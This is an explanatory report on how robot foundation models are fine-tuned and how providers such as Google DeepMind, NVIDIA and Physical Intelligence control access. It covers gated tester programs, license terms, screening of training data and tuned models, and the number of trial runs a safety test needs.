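# Access rules and license conditions for fine-tuning robot foundation models

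## How robot models are fine-tuned and where a provider can intervene

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks so that other firms can adapt it to their own machines. They adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of new data, usually recordings of one robot doing one job. The provider is the organisation that trained the model and sets the terms of access. The integrator is the firm that adapts the model, builds it into a working robot system and installs it.

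Providers offer these models on very different terms. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, gives selected testers access to its on-device model. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes the weights of its GR00T models under a commercial license. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence put code and weights online for anyone to try. These terms affect safety because fine-tuning changes a model after the provider has tested it, and access rules and license conditions give the provider some control over the result.

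### What the model takes in and puts out

A typical robot foundation model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings and returns motor commands. For GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, NVIDIA (2026) lists the inputs as color images, a language instruction, the positions and velocities of the joints, and the pose of the hand or gripper. The outputs are continuous numbers that map onto the directions in which the robot can move. The model has two networks with about three billion parameters in total. A vision-language model breaks the task into steps and passes its result to a motor network, which starts from random noise and refines it into movements while the robot is running.

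Given an instruction and a picture, a vision-language-action (VLA) model will produce some movement. It does not output words, and it cannot decline a request the way a chatbot can. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) traces these models from Google's RT-2 through the open models OpenVLA and Octo to Physical Intelligence's π0, and finds that all of them learn by imitation, do not represent what an action will lead to, and have "no mechanism to abstain." VLAs are still current, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced DeepMind's newest on November 10, 2026.

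### Why almost every integrator has to fine-tune

Unlike text from a language model, a motor command has an effect that depends on the robot executing it. The same command produces a different motion on a different arm or gripper. If the camera moves, the model receives images from an angle it was not trained on. A new task may also require motions absent from the training data.

Physical Intelligence (2025) expected people to use its π0 release mainly for fine-tuning on their own robots. It found that 1 to 20 hours of data was enough for a variety of tasks, but warned that the model, which it had developed for its own robots, "may or may not work for you." It also published several checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) already tuned for ALOHA, a common two-armed research robot, and cautioned that even these might be quite sensitive to how the robot is set up.

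Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives the model's success rates on robots introduced only in the last stage of training. On the SO101, a low-cost arm, success rose from 6.7% with the least data per task to 53.3% with the most. On a Dexmate robot, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. The previous version reached at most 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate. Much of the model's success on a new robot therefore depends on data from that robot, and even in the best result about one attempt in four failed.

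Fine-tuning a robot model takes little data, so a provider cannot count on expense to keep careless customers away. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) gives a figure of 50 to 100 demonstrations for a new task. A demonstration is one recorded example, usually made by a person steering the robot. DeepMind trained that first version only for ALOHA robots, then adapted it to a two-armed Franka and to Apollo, a humanoid. For the 2026 version, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples for an entirely new two-armed body.

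### One job from start to finish

An integrator who wants a two-armed robot to pack parts into boxes might have someone steer the arms through the task a hundred times while a computer records each demonstration. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the guide to a widely used robot-learning toolkit, describes a demonstration as synchronized camera video plus the actions the person took. If every recording shows a person finishing the job, the data contains no example of stopping because someone's hand is in the box.

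Next, the training program compares the movement the model predicts with the movement the person made, then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. With NVIDIA's tools, the integrator runs this training with one command on its own computer. The published example uses a single graphics processor and stops after at most 2,000 steps of 32 samples each. With Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, the software kit for its robot models, the tester instead uploads the recordings to DeepMind's data service, requests a training job and downloads the finished checkpoint. The demonstrations and the new weights therefore pass through DeepMind's computers before the integrator receives the tuned model.

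After fine-tuning, testing falls to the integrator, who may be in a hurry. Hugging Face's tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots* has users run the trained model on the robot and look at the results, using the example of a Lego block and a bin. This tests competence, but a robot can pass and still pack something that should never go in a box. To check for such errors, Parada recommends running the complete system through DeepMind's benchmark of semantic safety (whether an action makes sense given what the objects are and who is nearby) and having people deliberately try to provoke unsafe behavior.

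Installation connects the tuned model to the robot's control software. The software sends the model the latest images and joint readings, receives a short sequence of movements, carries it out and repeats the process. In NVIDIA's example, the model runs on the user's own machine, and this loop can run without sending anything to NVIDIA.

### Three safety layers, and the one that fine-tuning changes

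In a layered robot system, the VLA sits below an embodied reasoning model and above a low-level controller. The reasoning model is a vision-language model that plans the task and calls other software to move the robot. Many humanoids already pair such a model with a VLA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The low-level controller is conventional software that limits speed and force and prevents collisions, backed by an emergency stop. Google DeepMind recommends this arrangement to testers of its on-device model, with a reasoning model for semantic safety, controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

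The reasoning model is the part that can evaluate the task itself. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 receives the user's instruction, monitors the room, directs the VLA and tracks progress. Parada reports that it is better than its predecessors at detecting people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. DeepMind also built a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls and requests human help when it is uncertain.

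The controller has a much narrower job. It can keep an arm from striking a worker, but it cannot detect that the bottle in the gripper contains bleach and the container below it is a soup pot. Researchers who build VLAs still want this layer in place. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) calls for workspace limits, emergency-stop procedures and human supervision whenever such models run on real robots.

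Fine-tuning the VLA on a hundred demonstrations of box packing changes only the VLA. The reasoning model has separate weights, the controller is ordinary code, and the emergency stop is hardware and wiring, so they all stay the same. However, any caution that the provider trained into the VLA's weights can fade as the customer trains the model further, even if nobody intended it to.

This division has several weaknesses. The integrator decides whether to install a reasoning model at all, and must set new controller limits for a new arm. A model described as "reasoning" may also have its reasoning component inside the VLA, as GR00T N1.7 does, so anyone who holds the weights can retrain the reasoning along with the rest. DeepMind's safety tests of the on-device model covered specific robots, mostly stationary two-armed ones, so an integrator with a different robot starts without that evidence.

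Google DeepMind recommends a reasoning model as a safety layer, but in the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) it bars users from using its own model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Where people work within the robot's reach, safety therefore depends mostly on the controller and the stop button.

### Structured access and the scale of release

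The idea of letting people use a model without giving them a copy predates commercial VLAs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. It aims to prevent harmful use, intended or not, and to prevent users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The early example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved users could query over the internet but not download.

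Shevlane separates use controls from modification controls. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what, and can be built into the software or applied through procedure. For example, a developer who does not want a language model giving medical diagnoses can remove medical content from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification controls protect the use controls, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove a built-in limit.

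Shevlane argues that a developer cannot publish a model and hold back only the dangerous part. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about what it would write. Users could not use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer also cannot take back a file after releasing it, and recipients can pass it on.

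He therefore prefers models that stay on the developer's servers, and says local copies are difficult to control. But he concedes that some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to run locally because they cannot rely on a connection. The same is true of many robots. He also describes technical locks, such as a method that makes a network so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. Such a lock would leave a robot model of little use to most buyers, who need to fine-tune it first. His suggestion that customers modify a model indirectly, with the developer vetting each proposed change, is more promising for robotics. It is close to today's gated fine-tuning, in which only approved users can fine-tune a model, using the provider's tools.

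*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access to AI systems into six levels, rather than just open and closed: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API (which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers), downloadable, and fully open. The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control risks. Developers can also gate hosted, API or downloadable access by selecting who may use the system. On this scale, Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an API model, while GR00T N1.7 and π0 are downloadable. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a gated download. Solaiman considers gating an unreliable technical barrier for downloadable models. Recipients share files with colleagues, and the developer cannot monitor this. The weights of the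 image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after it was first released as a hosted model.

Solaiman and Shevlane have different worries. Solaiman lists the concentration of power in a few rich companies first among the considerations. Shevlane takes this objection seriously but replies that a free download lets each user do as they like without giving them any control over what others do. He looks to governments or independent bodies to provide shared control by setting the rules of access.

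### Four points at which a provider can act

A provider of robot models can apply these ideas in four ways: limiting who gets access, controlling the training job, controlling the robot while it runs, and setting license terms.

Before giving an applicant access to the model, the provider reviews what the applicant says about the firm, the robot and the intended use, and can refuse admission. Once an admitted firm has the weights, the provider can withhold the next version or further support, but it cannot recall the copy and may never learn who else has one.

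A provider can control a fine-tuning job only if it runs the job itself. DeepMind runs its testers' jobs, so it can inspect their demonstrations, refuse them, test the tuned checkpoint and withhold it. NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence see neither the demonstrations nor the checkpoint, because their users train on their own machines. A provider that runs the job loses control once the integrator downloads the checkpoint, and the integrator can keep training it elsewhere unless the provider has locked the file. The provider regains control if the integrator comes back for another job, which a new gripper or product line may well require.

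A provider can intervene on a running robot if part of the system, such as a reasoning model behind an API, still depends on the provider's servers. The provider can see the images and text that the robot sends, decline a request, change the rules or close the account. It can do this long after handing over the VLA's weights, because the reasoning model stays on its servers. But it cannot make the integrator use that model. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a model that calls a VLA or any other function the user defines, so the integrator connects the components and can choose a different planner or send instructions straight to the VLA. These controls also require a network connection. DeepMind handled semantic safety for its first on-device VLA through its Live API, an online service, but promoted the same VLA for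 places with little or no network. A robot there loses the online check whenever its connection drops.

A license binds the licensee even after the download, without any connection to the provider. Shevlane left licenses out of his analysis but thought developers could use them alongside technical controls. A provider can forbid listed uses or, as NVIDIA has done for GR00T, end the user's rights if someone removes or weakens a safety guardrail. But a license doesn't let the provider see how the robot is used. The provider has to learn of a breach from an employee, a customer, an audit or an accident report, and the robot keeps working until the provider acts.

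## Google DeepMind's tester program for on-device fine-tuning

Google DeepMind runs the main example of gated fine-tuning in robotics. Since June 2025 it has let selected outside developers, whom it calls trusted testers, fine-tune Gemini Robotics On-Device on DeepMind's computers and then run the result on their own robots. This VLA needs little enough computing power to run on the robot itself, and its first version was the first VLA that DeepMind offered for fine-tuning. On-Device 2 followed in July 2026.

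### Which models DeepMind keeps behind the gate

At the first launch, Parada wrote that DeepMind was "initially" releasing the model to a select group of testers. Thirteen months later, access was still restricted. Google DeepMind limits distribution of On-Device 2 to trusted testers in the model card, which includes a sign-up link, and lists the same status on the product page. In the July 2026 launch post, Parada instead writes of "early-access partners". This term may refer to the same testers, or it may also cover robot makers who work with DeepMind under separate agreements.

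DeepMind has made its reasoning models much more widely available than its VLAs. In September 2025, it opened Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to developers through an API but gave the VLA of the same generation, Gemini Robotics 1.5, only to select partners (Google DeepMind, 2025). In July 2026, it again let developers use the reasoning model, ER 2, through Google AI Studio, a website for building with Google's models, but gave both new VLAs only to partners.

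DeepMind surely restricts the on-device model partly because customers receive its weights, which they don't with a reasoning model served through an API. But DeepMind also restricts its full-size VLA, which it does not market for running locally, so concern about losing control of the weights can't be the only reason. A VLA moves heavy machinery, and it has to fit each customer's robot, which probably takes engineers' time that DeepMind can spare for only so many firms. There may also be commercial reasons.

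Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, does not show whether DeepMind has widened access to On-Device 2 since July 2026. Parada presented 2.5 as DeepMind's most capable VLA, but DeepMind has so far set access separately for each model, so it could offer a new VLA on looser or tighter terms without changing anything for On-Device 2 testers. The discussion below relies on the terms DeepMind published with On-Device 2 that July and on the public documentation of its software kit.

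### The four commands, from upload to download

Testers work through the Safari SDK. Anyone can install it from the public Python package index or read its source code on GitHub, but Google DeepMind's documentation states that most functions require membership in the tester program. DeepMind therefore restricts access at its servers rather than in the software. It also states that the SDK is not an officially supported Google product, which matters for firms planning to rely on it for a production line.

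The documentation names the first On-Device model, which is available to testers from version 2.4.1 of the kit. DeepMind aims to support the whole Gemini Robotics series. Testers adapt a model with a few typed commands.

The kit includes a library for logging the robot's data. The tester sends these recordings to DeepMind's data ingestion service with `upload_data` and can use `data_stats` to see what data is available for training. After the upload, DeepMind has copies of the robot's recorded actions and the tester's camera footage, which may show the firm's unreleased product or people who walked past.

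The documentation doesn't mention any check of these recordings for dangerous or careless demonstrations, though DeepMind may do one. The upload isn't evidence of a check, because DeepMind needs the data on its servers to train the model.

The `train` command starts the fine-tuning job and requires a task ID, a start date and an end date. The tester seems to select recordings by task and period rather than individually, in which case poor demonstrations would go into the training set with the good ones unless someone removes them or chooses dates that exclude them. The required inputs don't include what the robot is for, where it will work or who will be near it, though DeepMind might know this from the tester's application. DeepMind might also hold a job for review or test the finished model before handing it over, but the documentation describes neither step.

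Once the job has finished, the tester can run `serve` with the job's ID to make the tuned model available for a robot to query. DeepMind describes the command-line tool as a way to interact with its Gemini Robotics platform, which suggests that a served model runs on Google's machines, though the documentation does not specify where. If so, for as long as the tester relies on `serve`, DeepMind receives every image the robot sends and can switch the model off.

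The `download` command fetches the files that a training job produced, and DeepMind lists downloading the fine-tuned checkpoint among the kit's functions. After the download, the tester can disconnect from the network.

DeepMind is selling offline use, which requires the download, even though the download arguably weakens its control over access. DeepMind could keep every tuned model in its own hands by removing `download` and keeping `serve`, but the model would then no longer run on the device. DeepMind already offers a larger and better VLA to partners who don't need local operation.

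The public list has no command for deleting uploaded recordings, though a tester may still be able to get them deleted by asking. It also has no command for recalling a checkpoint or making one expire. It is unclear from the documentation whether testers receive the checkpoint as ordinary weights, which they could keep training on their own computers, or in a form meant only for running the model.

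### What the adaptation figures measure

The number of recordings the model needs partly determines how closely DeepMind could check a tester's recordings. DeepMind's figures give some idea of that number, though the tests for the two versions had different designs.

DeepMind measured how well the first version of the model learned new tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes seven dexterous tasks of varying difficulty, including zipping a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing. The model was fine-tuned on fewer than 100 examples for each task. In Parada's chart of the results, it succeeded in roughly 68% of attempts on average, compared with about 53% for the best competing on-device model and about 80% for DeepMind's full-size VLA.

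The smaller model failed about one time in three after fine-tuning, and the full-size model about one time in five. An integrator who wants to run offline has to accept a less capable model and the loss of DeepMind's online checks.

Moving the first version from ALOHA to a new robot was harder. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On Device* reported a 63% success rate on a Franka industrial robot, even for familiar tasks.

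DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on new robot bodies. The model's best success rates were 53.3% on the SO101 arm and 75.6% on the Dexmate robot.

DeepMind plots these results against hours of data rather than number of examples, so readers can't use them to confirm its other figure, that a new two-armed robot typically needs fewer than 200 examples. Parada's post doesn't include a success rate for that figure.

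The card also does not give the number of attempts behind each percentage, which may have been small. If each attempt was scored as either a success or a failure, the SO101 results are consistent with as few as 15 attempts per data point (1 success for the lowest result, 8 for the highest), and the Dexmate results with 45. With 8 successes in 15 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about a quarter and nearly four fifths. An improvement from 1 success with the first version to 8 would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the exact percentage is too uncertain for an integrator to rely on when planning a factory.

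The launch post is also in some tension with the card. Parada writes that the model adapts to bodies with "drastically different shapes, sensors and degrees of freedom." In the card, DeepMind lists two known limitations: generalizing to tasks unlike those in the training data, and controlling robots with many degrees of freedom, meaning many joints that move independently. Parada's claim and the second limitation can both be true if the new bodies are two-armed robots with simple grippers. Someone who read only the launch post might expect more from a humanoid with five-fingered hands than the card supports.

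The small amount of data makes DeepMind's oversight easier. A reviewer could watch a few hours of recordings from start to finish, but no one can review all the data used to train a large language model.

None of these figures covers safety, such as how close the arm came to somebody's face while zipping the lunch box.

### Safety advice in the two model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, how it was tested and its limitations. DeepMind published one for each version the day it launched, and the safety text changed considerably between versions.

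| | June 2025 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Risks discussed | Mistakes and misreading of instructions; bias; misuse, including jailbreaks | Content risks, which DeepMind considers minimal; mobile and whole-body robots, which it places out of scope |
| Safety tests | No tests of this model; general work on semantic safety and automated red-teaming | Evaluations and red-teaming on specific robots, tracking collisions, quality of motion and robustness |
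| Layer above the VLA | Reasoning model, recommended | Reasoning model, recommended |
| Layer below the VLA | Controllers for collision-free motion and force, recommended | The same plus balance control and hardware-specific safety mechanisms, recommended |
| Listed limitations | None | Unfamiliar tasks; robots with many degrees of freedom |

The newer card is more useful in most respects, since DeepMind names the hazards it tracked and the kinds of robot its evidence does not cover. But the card contains no results from the safety tests, including the collision rates DeepMind tracked.

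The 2026 card also omits misuse, which DeepMind named as a risk in 2025. DeepMind described it then as getting around a model's safety capabilities, including by new methods of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its limits. In the 2026 card, DeepMind argues that the model "inherently minimizes" the usual risks of generated content because it outputs movements, not text. This is true of risks from harmful text, but it doesn't address the use of a robot's movements to cause harm, which is the misuse worth worrying about.

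Neither card lists fine-tuning as a way a model might lose safe behavior, although the program exists to let testers fine-tune. The cards also don't compare the same model's safety scores before and after a typical round of training on outside data, which a tester would want to see. DeepMind's evaluations on specific robots may well have involved fine-tuned models, but DeepMind would have tuned those itself, presumably with more care than a small firm short on time.

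Google DeepMind was already recommending a reasoning model and controllers around the VLA in 2025. It uses the word "recommend" in both cards and doesn't make these layers a condition of access in either. Parada's first launch post is no stricter.

Based on the public documents alone, testers are responsible for building a safe robot. The agreement they accept when they join could make the advice binding.

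The check for hazardous commands and the safeguards against collision are separate from the VLA, so a tester who downloads a checkpoint has to provide both. The Decoder wrote in June 2025 that the system has multiple safety layers built in and checks commands for potential hazards, which fits the complete system that DeepMind describes but not the checkpoint alone.

Google DeepMind's software kit includes a framework for building agents, programs in which a Gemini model talks with the user and controls the robot by calling tools. The framework has tools for running an instruction, describing the scene and detecting whether a task has succeeded, along with a working example for the ALOHA robot. DeepMind also invites testers to build their own agents with it. A tester could add a safety check to such an agent but doesn't have to, and nothing in the documentation suggests that a downloaded vision-language-action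 (VLA) model refuses instructions from other software.

The framework also relies on DeepMind's online Live API, so a tester who picked the on-device model because the site has no network can't use it as it comes. That tester needs a reasoning model that runs locally, or else goes without.

According to Parada, DeepMind's responsible development team studies the real-world impact of all Gemini Robotics models, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the team's assessments and gives feedback to the developers. Parada mentions no similar review for the versions that testers fine-tune.

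### Admission, data and removal

Google DeepMind discloses little about its tester program beyond how to apply. People who want to test its current models, *Gemini Robotics 2*, can "share a few details" on the product page and join a waitlist. The page lists no admission criteria, so it is unclear whether DeepMind asks for a risk assessment, prefers firms with a safety record or favors large robot makers whose business it wants. DeepMind also works with hardware companies through what it calls deep research partnerships, and Parada thanks Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners. It is unclear whether such firms go through the waitlist.

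Neither the waitlist page nor the kit's public documentation covers who at DeepMind may look at a company's recordings of its workplace, how long DeepMind keeps them or whether it may use them to train later models. DeepMind named the tool for uploading and training "flywheel." A data flywheel is a loop in which customers' data improves a product, which then attracts more customers. The name may reflect DeepMind's plans, but it doesn't establish what the contract allows. A firm whose recordings show trade secrets should get DeepMind's answers on these points in writing before the first upload.

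The rules for removing testers are just as unclear from outside. The waitlist page, the model cards and the kit's documentation do not list grounds for expulsion, which might include ignoring the recommended safety layers or giving the tuned model to a customer who never applied. They also do not state whether an expelled tester must delete its checkpoints, what should happen to robots already running them, or whether a tester may sell a product that contains a tuned model, which is the main reason an integrator would tune one.

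Testers probably know more, since the kit's documentation refers to a user guide that DeepMind keeps up to date with them, and a company of its size is unlikely to share unreleased models without an agreement. That agreement could contain strict duties and a right to audit, or it could be a standard confidentiality form.

This secrecy is normal for a product in testing, but it prevents the public, including regulators and workers, from knowing whether DeepMind examines each applicant's plans for keeping people safe or admits firms in order of size. Rival developers who might want to copy a good selection process can't tell either.

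### What the gate achieves

Parada wrote that DeepMind was starting with testers to better understand the model's "usage and safety profile" and to gather feedback. That is an argument for learning on a small scale before a wider release. Parada did not claim that selected testers are safer than other users, or that limiting access would stop anyone from misusing the model.

The program probably meets its own standard, at least up to the point of download. DeepMind gets demonstrations from robots it doesn't own and of tasks it would not have thought of. It can see which training jobs testers repeat, which suggests that the first attempt went badly. It can also contact testers directly if it discovers a fault, whereas a company that has published weights for anyone to download can only post a notice.

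An offline robot does not send data back by itself, so DeepMind depends on testers to report how the tuned model behaves at work. Testers will readily report that the gripper drops things, but they have less reason to report that the arm nearly hit a colleague, particularly if they think DeepMind decides who gets the next model. A program meant to reveal a model's safety profile would benefit from protecting testers who report near misses. The waitlist page does not mention any such protection.

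Once a tester has downloaded a model, DeepMind's main leverage is control over access to the next version. If a firm with Dexmate robots had fallen out with DeepMind in early 2026, it would have been left with a model that succeeded in at most a third of attempts, while firms in good standing moved to one that succeeded in three quarters. This leverage lasts only as long as DeepMind's models improve quickly and no freely available model does the job as well.

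Choosing testers carefully helps protect against malicious people and incompetent firms. It does little about a competent, well-meaning tester whose hundred demonstrations happen to teach the robot to swing a knife through the space where a coworker usually reaches. DeepMind would rightly admit that tester. The error would be in the recordings and the tuned checkpoint, and DeepMind handles both before the tester gets the model back, so it could catch the error by checking them.

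Because the program has a limited number of testers, an engineer at DeepMind could watch the recordings and try out a tuned model on a robot before releasing it. If DeepMind opened the on-device model to everyone who can now use its reasoning model, it would have to automate these checks or drop them.

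## Screening a customer's training data and testing the tuned model

Some companies that fine-tune language models for customers already run automatic checks on the training data and the tuned model, and their documentation describes how the checks work.

### How hosted services check a tuned language model

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, describes the fullest procedure in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4 generation. Before training, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, the software simulates conversations with the tuned model and scores its answers in the same categories. If harmful answers are too frequent, the customer can't deploy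 the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check.

OpenAI tests tuned models in more detail on its own service. A customer uploads at least ten example prompts with the desired answers and chooses a base model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company then checks the tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and the disclosure of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed, so that they can change the data and train again.

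OpenAI also screens the training file, judging by the error messages its customers receive. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless files as unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model retrained on an old dataset with identical settings had failed the safety test, though the earlier model had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. An unexplained reversal like this would be expensive for an integrator with a production line waiting for its robots.

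Missing a harmful fine-tuning job matters more for safety than flagging a harmless one. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that researchers have shown that screening training data can miss harmful jobs.

Google and Amazon describe less screening and testing. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer picks a dataset and a base model and starts the job. Automatic evaluation afterwards is optional, and the guide's example scores the fluency of the answers. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* covers the format and quality of the data but doesn't describe a screen for harmful content, though Google may still run one.

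Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies more on monitoring the model in use. The April 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers AWS's service for models from several developers, says automated tests can fail a fine-tuning job if the model's responses conflict with the original developer's license or policies, and the customer may still have to pay. AWS may also run classifiers, programs that sort text by type of harm, on a tuned model's inputs and outputs, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't respond to its questions. The October 2026 version for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which has the same title, keeps the monitoring and the power to suspend but doesn't mention failed fine-tuning jobs.

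AWS can monitor a tuned model because the model runs on its servers. A provider of robot models can't do this once a customer downloads a checkpoint and runs it offline, so the test before the download matters more.

Not all of these services still accept new customers. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. In July it also shut out customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after January 6, 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The notice doesn't give safety as a reason. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced an extension of training on those two models for current customers.

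Google is still expanding its service, and made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The July 2026 text of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta and mentions no bar on new customers. Under its rules on retiring models, however, AWS closes a model to new customers and new fine-tuning jobs once it gives the model "Legacy" status. The service with the most detailed public test of tuned models is closing, and Google and AWS, which still take new customers, publish much less about their tests.

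### What software can find in a demonstration

Screening text works because instructions for building a bomb are harmful wherever someone reads them. A robot demonstration consists of video and joint positions, and whether the motion is dangerous depends on which robot repeats it and in what room. An arm that sweeps sideways at head height does no harm inside a fenced cell, but next to an aisle it could break someone's jaw. The same joint angles also make a longer arm reach farther, perhaps past the edge of the table.

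Robot researchers already filter demonstrations automatically, though mostly to improve learning. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), software discarded any recording whose jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes, exceeded a threshold. People then compared the video with an image of the robot drawn from the recorded joint positions and removed recordings where the two disagreed. *AXIS* (2026) describes a system that collects demonstrations through a web browser and rejects files with missing fields, impossible numbers, implausible jumps in the robot's position or a failed task.

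A provider could add safety checks to the same software:

| Check | What software could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Calculate the hand's speed from the joint positions, the timing and the robot's dimensions | Whether that speed is safe in the customer's room |
| Force | Flag peaks in readings from force sensors or motor currents | Contact on robots without suitable sensors; whether the object can take the force |
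| Distance to people | Detect people in the video and estimate how close the arm came | Anyone outside the camera's view, or who will work there later |
| Instruction labels | Search for dangerous tasks and compare each label with the video | Facts that the video doesn't show, such as the contents of an unmarked bottle |

Even the force check requires some knowledge of the room. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), a trial counts as unsafe if the robot presses on the table with more than 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. Contact on the hand counts only below the height of the table top, because the hand is supposed to touch objects above it. A provider applying this rule to a customer's recordings would have to know where the table was.

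Filters designed for quality can also remove examples that matter for safety. The reviewers in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) rejected demonstrations if a large part of a human body intruded on the robot's cameras. This keeps the images clean but leaves few training examples with people close by. The software in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) removes frames in which the robot stands still, except for useful pauses, such as waiting for a container to fill. A provider should make sure that its filter also keeps frames in which the robot is waiting for a worker to move a hand.

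People still have to make some judgments. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a large dataset of robot demonstrations, quality-control staff watched the videos and marked faults in twelve categories, including unintended contact. Software can help reviewers choose what to check. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) presents a way to score each demonstration using the robot's sensor readings, its progress on the task and reference recordings by experts, since a demonstration can succeed and still be jerky or bring a joint close to its limit.

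A provider could improve its screening by asking customers to submit, with their data, the site's maximum speed, the heaviest object and where people may stand. Software could then compare the recordings with the customer's limits. This check would still depend on the customer describing the site correctly, and it would not cover situations that nobody recorded. A model tuned on a hundred flawless demonstrations can behave unexpectedly when a box arrives upside down, and someone has to run the tuned model to find that out.

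### How many clean runs a test needs

Suppose a tuned model fails with probability *p* on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, or 50 robot-hours at one minute a run. One failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the tester would need roughly 4,700 runs in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.1%.

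Whether a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A robot that does one run a minute completes 480 in an eight-hour shift, so it would fail about once every two shifts. A factory can tolerate a dropped box that often, but not a blow to someone's head. To support a rate below one in a million, the robot would need three million runs without a failure, or nearly six years of continuous operation, so no provider can show by trial runs alone that a tuned VLA is that safe.

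Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten per task, and its authors put the resulting uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way for a model that succeeds half the time. They recommend at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. Even a perfect score proves little in a short test: *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. (This uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter than the 3/*n* rule.)

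A provider may also want to know whether fine-tuning has made a model worse. According to the calculation in *Physical AI*, reliably detecting a drop in success rate from 70% to 60% would take about 356 runs of each version. At one minute per run, that is about 12 robot-hours for a single task.

The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume independent trials. *Physical AI* points out that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, and the bounds don't cover changed conditions. If a robot packs the same box under the same lamp 3,000 times, the tester learns little about how it handles other boxes or lighting. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that when testing on objects the robot hasn't seen before, the number of different objects matters, not how many times the robot handles each one. A claim about safety around coworkers would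 presumably depend on how many people took part in the test and how differently they moved. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance, instead of stopping when the results look good. Another round of fine-tuning produces a different model, so the tester has to start the count again.

### Testing without the customer's robot

A provider can't keep a copy of every customer's robot, gripper and workplace, so it would have to do much of this testing in simulation. Google DeepMind already includes examples of simulated evaluation in its software kit. A conventional simulator computes motion and contact from a geometric description of the robot and its surroundings that someone has to build. A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The VLA acts on the predicted images, and another model, or a person, judges from the video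 whether the task succeeded.

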